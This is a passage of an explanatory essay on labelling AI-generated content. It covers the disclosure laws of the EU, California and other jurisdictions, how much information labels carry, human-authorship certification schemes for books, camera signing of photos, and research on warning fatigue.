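# Disclosing AI use when most tools contain AI: what labels still tell people, and when disclosure should be required

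## What AI disclosure is for, and how AI came to be in ordinary tools

AI disclosure is any statement, label or mark that tells someone AI was involved in making content, in an interaction or in a decision. Examples include the caption "AI-generated" under a picture, a note in a journal article that a chatbot polished the English, and a customer-service bot's opening message saying that it is a bot. Since chatbots and image generators reached the general public in 2022, legislatures, platforms, journals and courts have written many rules that call for such notices. Most of these rules treat AI as an exception that people would want flagged.

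That assumption is much less true now. "AI involvement" covers any contribution of an AI system to a piece of work, from correcting a spelling to producing the whole. By that definition, a large part of what people write, photograph and read now involves AI. Which disclosures are still useful, and how much or what kind of AI involvement should trigger them, depends first on who is telling whom, and why.

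### Who tells whom

Disclosure takes four main forms. A label, such as a caption, an icon or a spoken sentence, is a disclosure that people can see or hear without a special tool. Whoever publishes the content is normally responsible for labeling it.

A machine-readable mark is a sign of AI origin that software can detect and people normally cannot. It may be in a file's metadata or in the content itself, where it is called a watermark. The company that makes the AI tool adds the mark, and people benefit only if a platform or checking tool reads it and tells them the result. Californian law has used the word "manifest" for labels and "latent" for machine-readable marks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of a bill that legislators heard in June, collects the definitions.

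In an author's statement, the person who did the work declares any use of AI to an editor, a judge, a teacher or a client. The statement usually rests on the rules of an institution, and its accuracy depends on the author's memory and honesty. The fourth form is a notice that the maker of a chatbot or voice agent owes to the people who talk to it, telling them that it is a machine.

EU law places AI transparency duties on two groups: providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) class an advertising agency that uses AI to make a fake celebrity endorsement as a deployer. They do not class its designers as separate deployers, or a client who commissions the advertisement and leaves the choice of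 tools to the agency.

### Four purposes

Legislators most often cite preventing deception as the purpose of disclosure. The Californian committee recounts a fraud in Hong Kong in which a company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call where every other participant, including the chief financial officer, was a fake. Fraudsters won't label their fakes, so disclosure law can only work here indirectly, by having honest toolmakers mark everything by default, so that a fraudster must strip the mark or find a tool that never adds one. California has now also banned deleting digital watermarks, one of the new laws listed in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

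Another aim of disclosure is to let people choose, and it applies even when nobody is misled about anything that matters. Someone may want to know whether a friend wrote a condolence letter themselves, even if every word in it is true. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes this aim in terms of helping people make informed decisions and calibrate their trust.

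Accountability means that someone can be identified, asked to explain, made to correct an error and made to bear its consequences. The label "made with AI" provides none of this by itself, because it names nobody. California's more detailed mark provides only part of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, the mark must include the toolmaker's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, but the free tool for reading the mark generally may not reveal personal information. A voter who checks a suspicious video can therefore learn which company's software made it and when, but may still not know who typed the prompt.

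The last purpose of disclosure is to measure how much AI content circulates, and where. Regulators and researchers need marks that software can count or reports that they can add up, but the audience does not need to notice either. One of the laws that California's governor signed on 30 September 2026 requires employers to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff. This disclosure matters to the workers concerned, but it could also give the state statistics it does not now have.

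A single disclosure rarely serves all four purposes. An invisible mark works well for measurement, but it doesn't help readers choose unless a platform displays it. A caption helps readers choose but doesn't help with measurement, and it is lost when someone crops it out of the picture.

### Article 50 and the laws beside it

The EU's AI Act contains the most developed set of duties. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

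| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 50(1): tell people that they are interacting with an AI system | Provider | People who deal with the system directly | 2 August 2026 |
| Art. 50(2): mark AI-made or AI-altered output so that software can detect it | Provider | Anyone exposed to the output | 2 August 2026; for systems already on the market by then, 2 December 2026 |
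| Art. 50(3): tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | People exposed to the system | 2 August 2026 |
| Art. 50(4): label deep fakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | The audience | 2 August 2026 |

The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles something existing and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Exceptions to the duties include standard editing, cases where the AI is obvious, and published text for which a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility after human review. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that the delay for older systems expired on 2 December. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. In June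 2026 the European Commission published a voluntary code, described on its page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code offers companies a recognised way to comply and an optional EU icon for labels.

The marking and labelling duties are separate, so a deployer who publishes a deep fake cannot rely on the provider's invisible mark to meet the labelling duty. The scheme also has large gaps by design. The Act does not cover a private person who makes and posts a deep fake for fun. A platform that only carries other people's AI content is not a deployer, though the European Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

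Other jurisdictions have drawn the circle differently:

- China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require both visible labels and marks in file metadata, and they oblige platforms to look for the marks and flag content that appears to be AI-made.
- California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and an amendment that applied at once on 30 September removed users' right to the option of a visible label, while keeping machine-readable marks on images, video and audio. Large platforms must let users inspect this information from January 2027, and cameras and other capture devices follow in 2028, according to Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).
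- South Korea's AI Basic Act has required AI businesses to mark generated content since January 2026, but the government has suspended fines for at least a year, as 문 (2026), in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?*, reported, and the duty skips the platforms where the content spreads, a gap that a lawyer criticised in 홍 (2026), in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백…”별도 법률로 규율해야*.
- India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, demand prominent labels and, as Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026) explains, make large social media platforms ask users to declare AI content and then verify the answer.

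California's legislature set out to label AI content, but dropped its only visible label within two months of the start date. The bill's sponsor worried that such labels lead people to assume everything unlabelled is authentic.

Companies, meanwhile, have trouble telling what they must label. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the South Korean government's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Basic Act, 212 of them about its transparency duties. Some of this confusion is normal for a new statute, but some probably arises because AI itself no longer has clear boundaries.

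### AI in ordinary tools

AI entered everyday software gradually, mostly as a feature of products people already had. Spelling and grammar checkers moved from fixed rules to learned models, and email programs began to finish sentences. After 2022, the makers of word processors and operating systems added functions that rewrite, shorten or draft whole passages. Apple's version works almost anywhere a person can type on its devices. The Swiss-Japanese company iA took a different approach with its text editor, which has let writers mark which words came from AI since 2023. One reason, the company writes in *Nothing to Hide* (2026), is that people forget what they typed and what they pasted in.

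Phone cameras changed earlier, and fewer people noticed. For about a decade they have merged several exposures into one picture, and machine-learning models now reduce noise and sharpen the result before the owner sees it. Google's Pixel 10 Pro, on sale since August 2025, also uses a generative model at extreme zoom to add detail that the lens did not resolve. A count of "photographs involving AI" would include nearly every picture from a current phone.

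The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. That month, 58% of the adults saw at least one. In July, Google said the summaries had over two billion monthly users. Since 2023, Zoom has included an AI assistant that writes up meetings in its paid plans at no extra charge. Microsoft and Google sell similar functions, so a colleague who receives the minutes may not know whether a person wrote them.

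AI use in published text is harder to count because the evidence is statistical. Liang, Zhang, Codreanu and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, compared word frequencies before and after chatbots arrived. They estimated that by late 2024 language models had written or substantially altered about 18% of the text in US consumer complaints about financial services, and up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases. Their method estimates the share for a whole body of text but cannot identify individual documents. For books, iA cites a study of 14,000 self-published novels on Amazon in which an AI checker flagged the prose of one in five. The checker can be wrong, so some of those authors may have written every word themselves. Newspapers and scientific journals also carry AI-assisted text, often without saying so. All these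 figures are outside estimates, made without any disclosures to count.

### When a disclosure is worth having

Governments relied on disclosure long before AI, for food, cars, loans and factories, with mixed results. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure changes behaviour only when the information becomes part of existing routines. People must receive it when and where they make a decision, in a form they can use. The organisation that disclosed it must then notice their response and have a reason to change.

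Their favourite example of successful disclosure is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County post by the door. Diners see the grade when choosing where to eat, and some avoid a restaurant with a C, so its owner loses money until the kitchen is cleaner. The opposite case is the colour-coded terrorism alert system that the United States introduced in 2002, because everyone heard that the threat was "elevated" but hardly anyone could say what to do differently.

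This account gives a working four-part test for AI disclosure. A disclosure is meaningful if people notice it, it is accurate, it is informative, and someone can act on it.

Regulators have explained most clearly what it takes for people to notice a disclosure. The European Commission does not accept a notice that people can easily miss in normal use, such as one in the terms of use or under layers of menus. A machine-readable mark has to be detected by a program, so the test becomes whether the program shows the result to anyone.

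To disclose AI use accurately, people have to know how AI was used. A toolmaker knows what its own model produced, but an author who has worked for six months with a grammar checker, a search engine and a note-taker all running models in the background may not know what AI contributed.

A disclosure is informative if it changes what a sensible person would believe about the content. A disclosure can comply with the law without being informative. At a seminar in Seoul that 문 covered, a lawyer advised game companies that they could defend themselves adequately with internal logs and a general notice, on a loading screen or in the terms of service, that AI had helped with some backgrounds and characters. A player who read that notice would still not know which backgrounds and characters AI had helped with, or how much it had contributed to them.

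People can act on a disclosure by hanging up, checking a second source, buying a different book or making a complaint. The person who acts may be a journalist or a regulator instead of the original recipient. Article 50(3) gives people limited help in deciding how to act. It requires a deployer to tell people that an emotion-recognition system is operating, but not what the system is for, which most people would want to know before deciding whether to stay. Data protection law may separately require deployers to disclose that purpose.

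Unlike restaurant hygiene grades, which an inspector awards on a scale, most AI disclosures come from people who have something to lose by making them. These disclosures also show only whether AI was used, though its use can range from correcting a comma to writing a whole novel.

### Five test cases

Five cases, chosen to pull in different directions, will serve to try out each proposed rule.

A job applicant writes a cover letter, and the word processor corrects the spelling with a learned model. This is AI use by definition, but it is hard to name anything the employer would do with that information, except perhaps if the job is proofreading.

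A tenant photographs a damp wall to show the landlord, and the phone automatically sharpens the picture, probably without the tenant knowing. The Californian bill, as it stood in June 2026, listed sharpening, along with cropping and resizing, as a "minor modification". That seems plainly right for a holiday picture, but if a picture may end up as evidence, someone could want to know exactly what the phone did.

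A news site has a model summarise a long report, and an editor checks the summary against the original, corrects it and publishes it. AI wrote most of the words, and the editor vouches for them.

*The cloned voice.* Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a recording spread in which a leading candidate seemed to boast of having rigged the vote. The candidate lost. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treats the audio as having influenced the election, though the loss alone doesn't prove that. The committee's American example is less clear. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and didn't say it was satire until two days later. Of the five cases, this one most clearly needs disclosure, and the maker is least likely to volunteer it.

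A patient writes to a clinic about a side effect. A model drafts the reply, and a doctor reads it, approves it and sends it under the doctor's own name. On the Commission's reading of Article 50, the chatbot notice doesn't apply because the doctor stands between the patient and the AI system, and the text label doesn't apply because a private message is not published text. Yet the patient may care a good deal whether the doctor thought about the answer or approved it routinely after dozens of others.

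## How much a label tells people when almost everything involves AI

Steam, a large online store for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since early 2024. Matt Workman wrote on X that Steam and every other digital marketplace should drop the label because it no longer mattered. In November 2025 Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of the games company Epic, agreed that game stores should drop it because "AI will be involved in nearly all future production", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Epic’s Tim Sweeney says it ‘makes no sense’ for game stores*. When someone objected that customers deserve to know, Sweeney asked why stores shouldn't also make developers disclose their brand of shampoo.

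Epic runs a rival store with no such rule, so Sweeney has an interest in the outcome. The argument is still a serious one. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Nearly all content will involve AI.
2. A label that applies to nearly everything gives people almost no information.
3. A disclosure that gives people almost no information isn't worth its cost.
4. So stores, platforms and legislators should drop AI labels.

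With his shampoo joke, Sweeney makes a different argument, that AI use is irrelevant to someone buying a game. Developers use many brands of shampoo, so a shampoo label would be informative, but no player cares which brand a developer uses. But AI use is relevant to some buyers. Video Games Chronicle notes that players who object to generative AI can use Steam's notice to decide whether to buy.

Sweeney also accepts AI tags in art exhibitions, where they disclose authorship, and in marketplaces that license digital content, where buyers need to know what rights they are getting. AI could easily become as common in stock images as in games, and Sweeney's reason for tagging the images would still hold. So even on Sweeney's view, the case for a label depends partly on what people can do with the information, not only on how common AI is.

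### How much content involves AI

If even spelling correction counts as involvement, the claim that nearly all content will involve AI is already close to true. Nearly every photo from a current phone would count. Sweeney's word, "production", is also broad. A studio whose programmers use a coding assistant has used AI in production, even if people drew every image and voiced every line in the game.

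The claim that almost everything involves AI is much weaker for content that AI wrote. Even for press releases, the word-frequency estimate from late 2024 was below a quarter, though the share has probably risen since. The AI checker whose results iA cites flagged one self-published novel in five. In *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, Friedman, who reports on the publishing business, offers a hunch that 25 to 50% of nonfiction books now contain some AI-generated or AI-assisted text, and that such books may soon be the majority. The hunch is based on conversations with small presses that had run their authors' manuscripts through a detector.

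Friedman's category also covers very different kinds of books. It includes a history book with a few machine-polished paragraphs. *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study that found thousands of self-published titles on Amazon that were at least 50% AI-generated, and the category would include those too. A rule that covers only the second kind of book would apply to far fewer titles. The definition therefore largely determines how common labelled books will be.

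### What a yes-or-no label is worth

Information theory offers a way to measure how much a label adds. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a share *p* of items has a label, then checking one item for it yields, on average,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. That comes to about 0.29 bits when 5% of items have the label, 1 bit at 50%, and 0.29 bits again at 95%. Sweeney is right, then, that a label on nearly everything carries little information. A label on hardly anything carries equally little, on average.

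When 95% of items have the label, seeing it on an item gives a reader only 0.07 bits of information, while finding it missing gives 4.3 bits because that is much less expected. The few unlabelled items therefore provide about three quarters of the label's average of 0.29 bits per item. But a missing label means something only if people label honestly. If 950 of 1,000 items involve AI and everyone complies, all 50 unlabelled items are free of AI. If one AI user in ten leaves the label off, another 95 items are unlabelled, and an unlabelled item has only about a one-in-three chance of being free of AI.

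For books, the formula's results count against Sweeney's side. If a label for AI-written text applied to one book in five, it would carry 0.72 bits, and across Friedman's range it would carry between 0.81 bits and the maximum of 1. Such a label would be close to its most informative now. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI content. But it doesn't show their answers to buyers, according to a letter Friedman printed from Mary Rasenberger, chief executive of the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation.

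Bits measure how unsure people were about whether AI was involved, but most people want to know something else, such as whether a post is meant to deceive them. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 posts are deceptive and that all 10 used AI. Without a label, a reader should put the chance that any given post is deceptive at 1%. If only 50 of the posts used AI, a label raises that chance to 10 in 50, or 20%. If 950 did, a label raises it to 10 in 950, or about 1.05%, a change too small for readers to notice or use. A narrower label covering just 30 posts, including the 10 deceptive ones, would raise it to 10 in 30, or about 33%.

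| Posts with the label, out of 1,000 | Information in the label | Chance that a labelled post is deceptive | Share of the uncertainty about deception that the label removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (AI use is rare) | 0.29 bits | 20% | 55% |
| 950 (AI use is nearly universal) | 0.29 bits | 1.05% | 1% |
| 30 (a narrower label) | 0.19 bits | 33% | 66% |

The last column applies the same formula to deception instead of AI use, comparing a reader's uncertainty before and after checking for the label. The narrow label carries the fewest bits but reduces uncertainty about deception the most. A label for AI use in general becomes less useful as AI spreads, but a label can avoid this if its definition stays close to what people want to know.

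The example favours labels by assuming that every deceptive post has one. People who set out to deceive will leave the label off. If all 10 do, the narrow label covers 20 honest posts and no deceptive ones, so a reader who distrusts labelled posts distrusts only honest ones. If the platform finds and labels 5 of the 10, 20% of labelled posts (5 of 25) are deceptive, compared with about 0.5% of the rest. A narrow label can therefore stay informative despite a good deal of cheating, but only if someone other than the poster can apply it.

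### Whether a weak disclosure is worth its cost

How much attention a disclosure takes up depends on its form. A caption on every picture takes some of every viewer's attention. Google's Messages app requires less. Since September 2026, a person who receives a picture, video or recording can press and hold it, tap "Info", and see how it was made or edited, if the file has a record of that. Sood (2026) points out in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos* that the app doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake. But people who don't care about the information never see it, so it can be worth providing even if few people look.

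The benefit of a label also depends on the stakes, which bits don't measure. A company that licenses a picture for an advertising campaign may have no exclusive right to it if the picture was made by AI. One mistake is expensive, so it makes sense for the company to check every picture, even if 95 in 100 checks give the same answer. Someone scrolling past the same pictures on a phone doesn't have that reason to check.

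Sweeney's complaint does fit many of the notices developers write. On the Steam page for the shooter *ARC Raiders*, quoted by Video Games Chronicle, the developers say that they "may use" procedural and AI-based tools to help create content, and that the result reflects the team's own creativity. Almost any studio could truthfully publish that. A player who minds AI voices but not AI-assisted code learns nothing from it. A specific description would help this player even if every game on Steam used AI, because it could distinguish many kinds of AI use, while a yes-or-no label only separates games that use AI from games that don't. iA goes further and wants writers to show exactly which words came from AI, as they would with a quotation. This is hard to do without a text editor like the one iA sells.

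So the argument counts against vague, universal notices but not against other disclosures. Labels could either cover only the AI uses that matter or mark human work instead, since it is becoming rare.

### Narrowing the label

Instagram moved towards a narrower AI label on 2 December 2026. It already required users to label AI-generated content, but many didn't. It now focuses on images and videos that show realistic people and scenes, and will stop recommending these posts if their creators don't label them (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Cartoons, illustrations and other clearly stylised work are exempt, as are small edits such as cropping or brightening, according to AiSeek's news summary *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). In August, the company had also changed its profile tags to make clear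 when users are dealing with an AI-generated character (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram updates tags for AI profiles*).

In terms of the worked example, Instagram is trying to cut the number of labelled posts from 950 to nearer 30, and to detect the posts whose makers won't label them. The new label will still cover much more than deceptive posts. For example, a realistic AI picture of a beach needs the label even if it misleads nobody about a real hotel.

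Narrowing also makes the rule harder to apply. Software can record that someone used an AI tool, but whether viewers might mistake the result for a photograph is a matter of degree. Instagram admits that its systems will sometimes get this wrong, and lets creators request a review. A creator whose style is close to realism may lose the chance to reach new followers while waiting for the review, and will be tempted to label everything just in case, which would make the label broad again if many creators did this.

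### Marking human work

When 95% of items involve AI, marking the 5% made without it provides the same 0.29 bits of information as labeling the 95%. But people have more reason to use the human mark, because it earns them credit, whereas admitting to AI use may count against them. Honest people will use the mark without a law requiring it, and some dishonest people will use it falsely.

The Authors Guild launched a mark of this kind for books, called "Human Authored", in January 2025. It was limited to Guild members until March 2026, when the Guild opened it to anyone whose book is published in the United States. By then more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026). The British Society of Authors launched its version the same month, and Dillon (2026), in *Human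 Authored*, counted over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books by September. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November and had registered close to a hundred authors by the next morning. Together, these schemes cover a very small part of the books on sale.

The mark means that one or more people wrote all but a trifling amount of the text. It doesn't apply to the cover, and translations and audiobook narrations need separate certificates. Nobody at the Guild reads the manuscript. According to the Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, an outside company verifies the identity of anyone who isn't already a member. The author then signs a licence for each title, promising that the book meets the definition, and non-members pay $10. Every title gets a number in a public database, and authors need special permission to register more than ten titles a year. An author who lies breaches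 the contract, infringes the Guild's trademark and may be liable for consumer fraud.

Friedman, a Guild member who also has a marketing partnership with it, objects that certification isn't meaningful without independent verification. Rasenberger replies that most authors are honest, that few would risk liability of hundreds of thousands of dollars for a logo, and that much of the economy depends on enforceable promises. The Guild adds that publishers already rely on an author's signed statement that a book is original.

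The mark's usefulness depends on whether the Guild's rules put off dishonest authors much more than honest ones. Suppose people wrote 600 of 1,000 new books and AI wrote much of the other 400. If 60 of the human authors register and only 4 of the others do, 94% of the marked books are human-written, and a reader can rely on the mark fairly well without any inspection. If 20 of the others register, the figure drops to 75%. If 40 do, it drops to 60%, the same as for all 1,000 books, so the mark is worthless.

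Some of the rules probably do. The limit of ten titles is a nuisance mainly for people who mass-produce books, and Rasenberger expects the combination of several steps and a fee to deter scammers. But Friedman is less worried about scammers than about established authors who aren't frank about their AI use, or who think their use is acceptable. An identity check doesn't stop these authors, since they are who they say they are. The threat of a lawsuit should deter them, but only if someone can show that AI wrote the text, and the Guild itself says it knows of no truly reliable test. The comparison with publishing contracts is weak here, because a plagiarised book can be compared with the earlier one, but there is usually nothing to compare pasted AI text with.

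Other schemes do more to verify their labels. Books by People, a British organisation, interviews publishers and then examines each book's manuscript history, its rights agreements and what Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* calls a "signature analysis". Verify My Writing, which Friedman describes, gives its seal to text that scores at least 95 out of 100 on an AI detector, so the seal's reliability depends on the detector's. A less strict scheme gives authors a seal for $50 a year and a pledge. Such pledges can be wrong. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* recalls a cover artist who swore that no AI had helped with a picture, which turned out to be untrue. Hypebot's *'Human-First' Is a Promise Nobody Can Check Yet* (2026) describes a similar problem in music, arguing that tags such as "human-first" will stay marketing until the industry agrees on a neutral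 standard and distributors enforce disclosure.

Degen (2026), in *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans*, rejects the demand for proof. Degen, who helped set up the Canadian scheme and registered a mystery novel with the British one, regards the mark as a promise from the writer to the reader, backed by a signed legal declaration. This is a fair account of what the mark can offer, because it gives the reader a named person who has put something at risk, which the caption "made with AI" never does. It is less clear whether readers want this. Friedman found no study showing that certified books sell better or at higher prices, though her copyeditor, who reads a lot of fiction, wrote that she would value such a signal.

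Authors who don't take part have a different worry. Friedman quotes one who asked whether shoppers would assume that AI had written every book without the mark. That assumption would be wrong at present. In the example above, with 60 honest registrations and no false ones, 57% of the unmarked books are still human-written, barely less than the 60% on the whole shelf. But if 540 of the 600 human authors registered, only 13% of the unmarked books would be human-written, and shoppers would have good reason to be suspicious. The scheme therefore becomes less voluntary as more authors join. Ten dollars is not much for a novel that took three years, but the fee falls on writers who haven't changed how they work, and they pay it again for each title and each substantially revised edition.

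### Showing that a camera took the picture

Photographers can offer firmer evidence than a promise, because a camera can authenticate a picture as it is taken. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a feature for the iPhone 18 Pro. *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) explains how it works. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, works at WITNESS, a human rights group that has built tools for trustworthy capture.

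The phone's owner switches on a mode in which the camera's sensor cryptographically signs its raw data before any software can change it. If the owner later wants proof, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the data into a viewable picture and sign the result. The owner then has a normal photo, which they can edit freely, and a Reference Image, which still shows anything erased from the photo. Apple's signature is the same on every Reference Image and doesn't identify the photographer, which matters to people who document abuses.

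This would help the tenant with the damp wall. If the landlord claims that the phone exaggerated the stain, the tenant can produce a version without the phone's sharpening. That version wouldn't prove whose wall it is, because the feature doesn't rely on location data. It also wouldn't prove that the scene was genuine, because someone could point the camera at a screen showing an AI-made picture. Apple hasn't specified in its technical paper whether its fraud checks look for this. Those checks include a secret AI model that scores whether the raw data has the physical traits of an Apple sensor, so on the broad definition, even Apple's proof that a camera took the picture involves AI.

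The burden on small creators is heavier here than for books. The tenant needs one of the newest and most expensive phones, and has to think to turn the mode on before taking the picture. Other makers also attach signed records to their files. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by a body that promotes such records, credits Google's Pixel 10 with bringing them to millions of people, and mentions a professional Sony video camera. Device sales show how many people could use a camera's record, but not how many ever check one. Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label could help by showing the result to viewers who would never look for it.

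### What still counts as human

Labels that mark human work still require someone to decide how much AI is too much, which these labels were meant to make unnecessary. AiSeek reports that Instagram's camera label also covers pictures with minor edits, so someone has to decide which edits are minor. Apple has to allow some processing, because nobody can view raw sensor data as a picture, and it settled on the minimum needed.

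The Authors Guild allows AI spelling and grammar checkers in books it certifies as human-authored, so the job applicant's corrected cover letter would pass if the scheme covered letters. The original terms also allowed AI for "brainstorming" and "outlining". After authors complained, the Guild accepted that a detailed AI outline could replace much of the human creativity in a book, and it removed both words from the definition, as it explained in *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. Its FAQ, however, still permits both if the use is merely preparatory and no AI-generated text ends up in the book. The Canadian scheme also allows outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A novelist who writes every sentence but takes the whole plot from a chatbot can apparently call the book human-authored in both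 countries, which would surprise many readers.

Editing is no easier to judge. The Guild says a book may or may not qualify if its author had AI edit the whole manuscript. It suggests asking whether a human editor who made the same changes could claim to be a co-author, and it refers difficult cases to copyright lawyers, whom few self-published authors will hire. Some authors can't answer the question even in good faith. A reader who commented on Friedman's article asked how someone who had worked on a manuscript for several years could know whether its first editor had used AI, or remember which paragraph a chatbot had helped to fix.

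Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers considered an AI-free sticker but rejected it as unworkable. They instead adopted a model contract under which disclosure of AI use is a matter between author and publisher. Unlike a shopper looking at a sticker, a publisher can ask follow-up questions.

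## Label fatigue: why people stop noticing frequent warnings

Readers probably don't look at every label, although the calculations for 50 and 950 labeled posts assume they do. They probably also pay less attention to a label the more often they see it, which is called label fatigue. If this effect is strong, a label on nearly everything will go unnoticed by most people, in addition to carrying little information.

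### What label fatigue is not

Someone who scrolls past a label may have reasonably decided that it is useless. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, defended this behaviour in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Browsers warn people when a website's security certificate looks wrong, and Herley found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved a user from harm. A Steam player has similarly little reason to pay attention to the notice that the developers of *ARC Raiders* "may use" AI tools, and making the notice brighter would only waste more of the player's time.

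Other people never noticed the label, or never understood it. In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), blind and low-vision users often missed single-line AI labels on videos, partly because the page layout made the labels hard to reach. One participant concluded that a video had been "edited or messed with", but not necessarily that AI had made it.

These cases need different remedies. If people notice a label again when only its appearance changes, the cause was fatigue. If they start heeding it once it becomes more reliable, they had good reason to ignore it before. If they start heeding it once it is explained, they hadn't understood it.

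In practice, the causes overlap. A person who has sensibly dismissed forty false alarms may dismiss the next warning without reading it, even though it may be genuine.

### How habituation works

Psychologists call the process underlying label fatigue habituation. It is one of the simplest forms of learning, and even sea slugs do it.

People look at an unfamiliar notice and work out what it means. If nothing important follows, the brain keeps a rough model of the notice and spends less effort the next time it sees a match. After more repetitions, people recognise the notice by its shape and position and dismiss it without reading, so they may also miss a change in the wording.

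Habituation is faster when repetitions come close together and when the stimulus is weak, so a small grey caption should fade sooner than a warning that fills the screen. Attention partly recovers after a break. Habituation also spreads to things that look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* (Vance, Eargle and colleagues, 2019) found that people who had got used to ordinary notifications also paid less attention to security warnings that resembled them. An AI label in small text under a username looks a lot like a "Sponsored" tag, so some people may pay less attention to AI labels from the first one they see.

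### Browser warnings

*Alice in Warningland* (2013), by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, is the largest field study of computer warnings. It used Chrome and Firefox data on more than 25 million warnings, mostly from May and June 2013, to measure how often people continued to the site anyway. People clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings and 23% of Chrome's. For certificate warnings, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

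This was better than many researchers expected, since earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore nearly all warnings. The evidence for fatigue is narrower. Chrome users clicked through the most common type of certificate error faster and more often than the rarer types, as we would expect from habituation. Firefox also saved users' site approvals by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings. But the two browsers' warnings differed in other ways, and users may have had good reason to think the common error was harmless, so click data alone can't separate habit from judgement.

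Brain imaging measures attention more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed 25 people the same warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual-processing areas dropped sharply at the second viewing and kept falling. People are unlikely to have consciously judged the warnings useless that quickly. The drop was smaller for "polymorphic" warnings, which kept the same message but changed their appearance each time.

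The same group then tested how long the effect lasts and whether it changes behaviour. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eye movements over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell, although it partly recovered between days. In a three-week field experiment, about a hundred people installed apps on their phones and saw warnings about the permissions some apps requested. People who saw standard warnings heeded them less and less, while those who saw varied warnings also became less careful, but much more slowly.

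### Drug alerts in hospitals

Electronic prescribing software may warn doctors about an allergy, a duplicate prescription or a dangerous combination of drugs. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of the research, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. People often cite such figures as proof of "alert fatigue".

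They prove less than that. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined about 157,000 alerts, of which clinicians had overridden 53%. The researchers then checked a sample of the overrides and judged about half of them appropriate. The details are more useful than the average:

| Type of alert | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of those overrides that were appropriate |
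|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% |

Clinicians overrode allergy warnings and kidney warnings equally often, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings and nearly always wrong to override the kidney warnings. How often people ignore a warning therefore doesn't show whether they are tired of it.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues used the records of 112 primary care clinicians to try to find out whether clinicians ignore alerts because they get too many at once or because they gradually get used to them. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. But clinicians' response to newly introduced alerts didn't decline over time, which it should have done if they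 were getting used to them. The main problem seems to have been too many alerts at once. This suggests that the number of AI labels on a screen could matter as much as the number someone has seen before.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, shows how a law can produce too many warnings even when every business behaves sensibly. A business with ten or more employees must warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business that leaves out a required warning faces penalties of up to $2,500 a day per violation. Private citizens can sue, keep a quarter of the penalty, and recover their legal fees. The business must prove that the exposure is low enough to need no warning.

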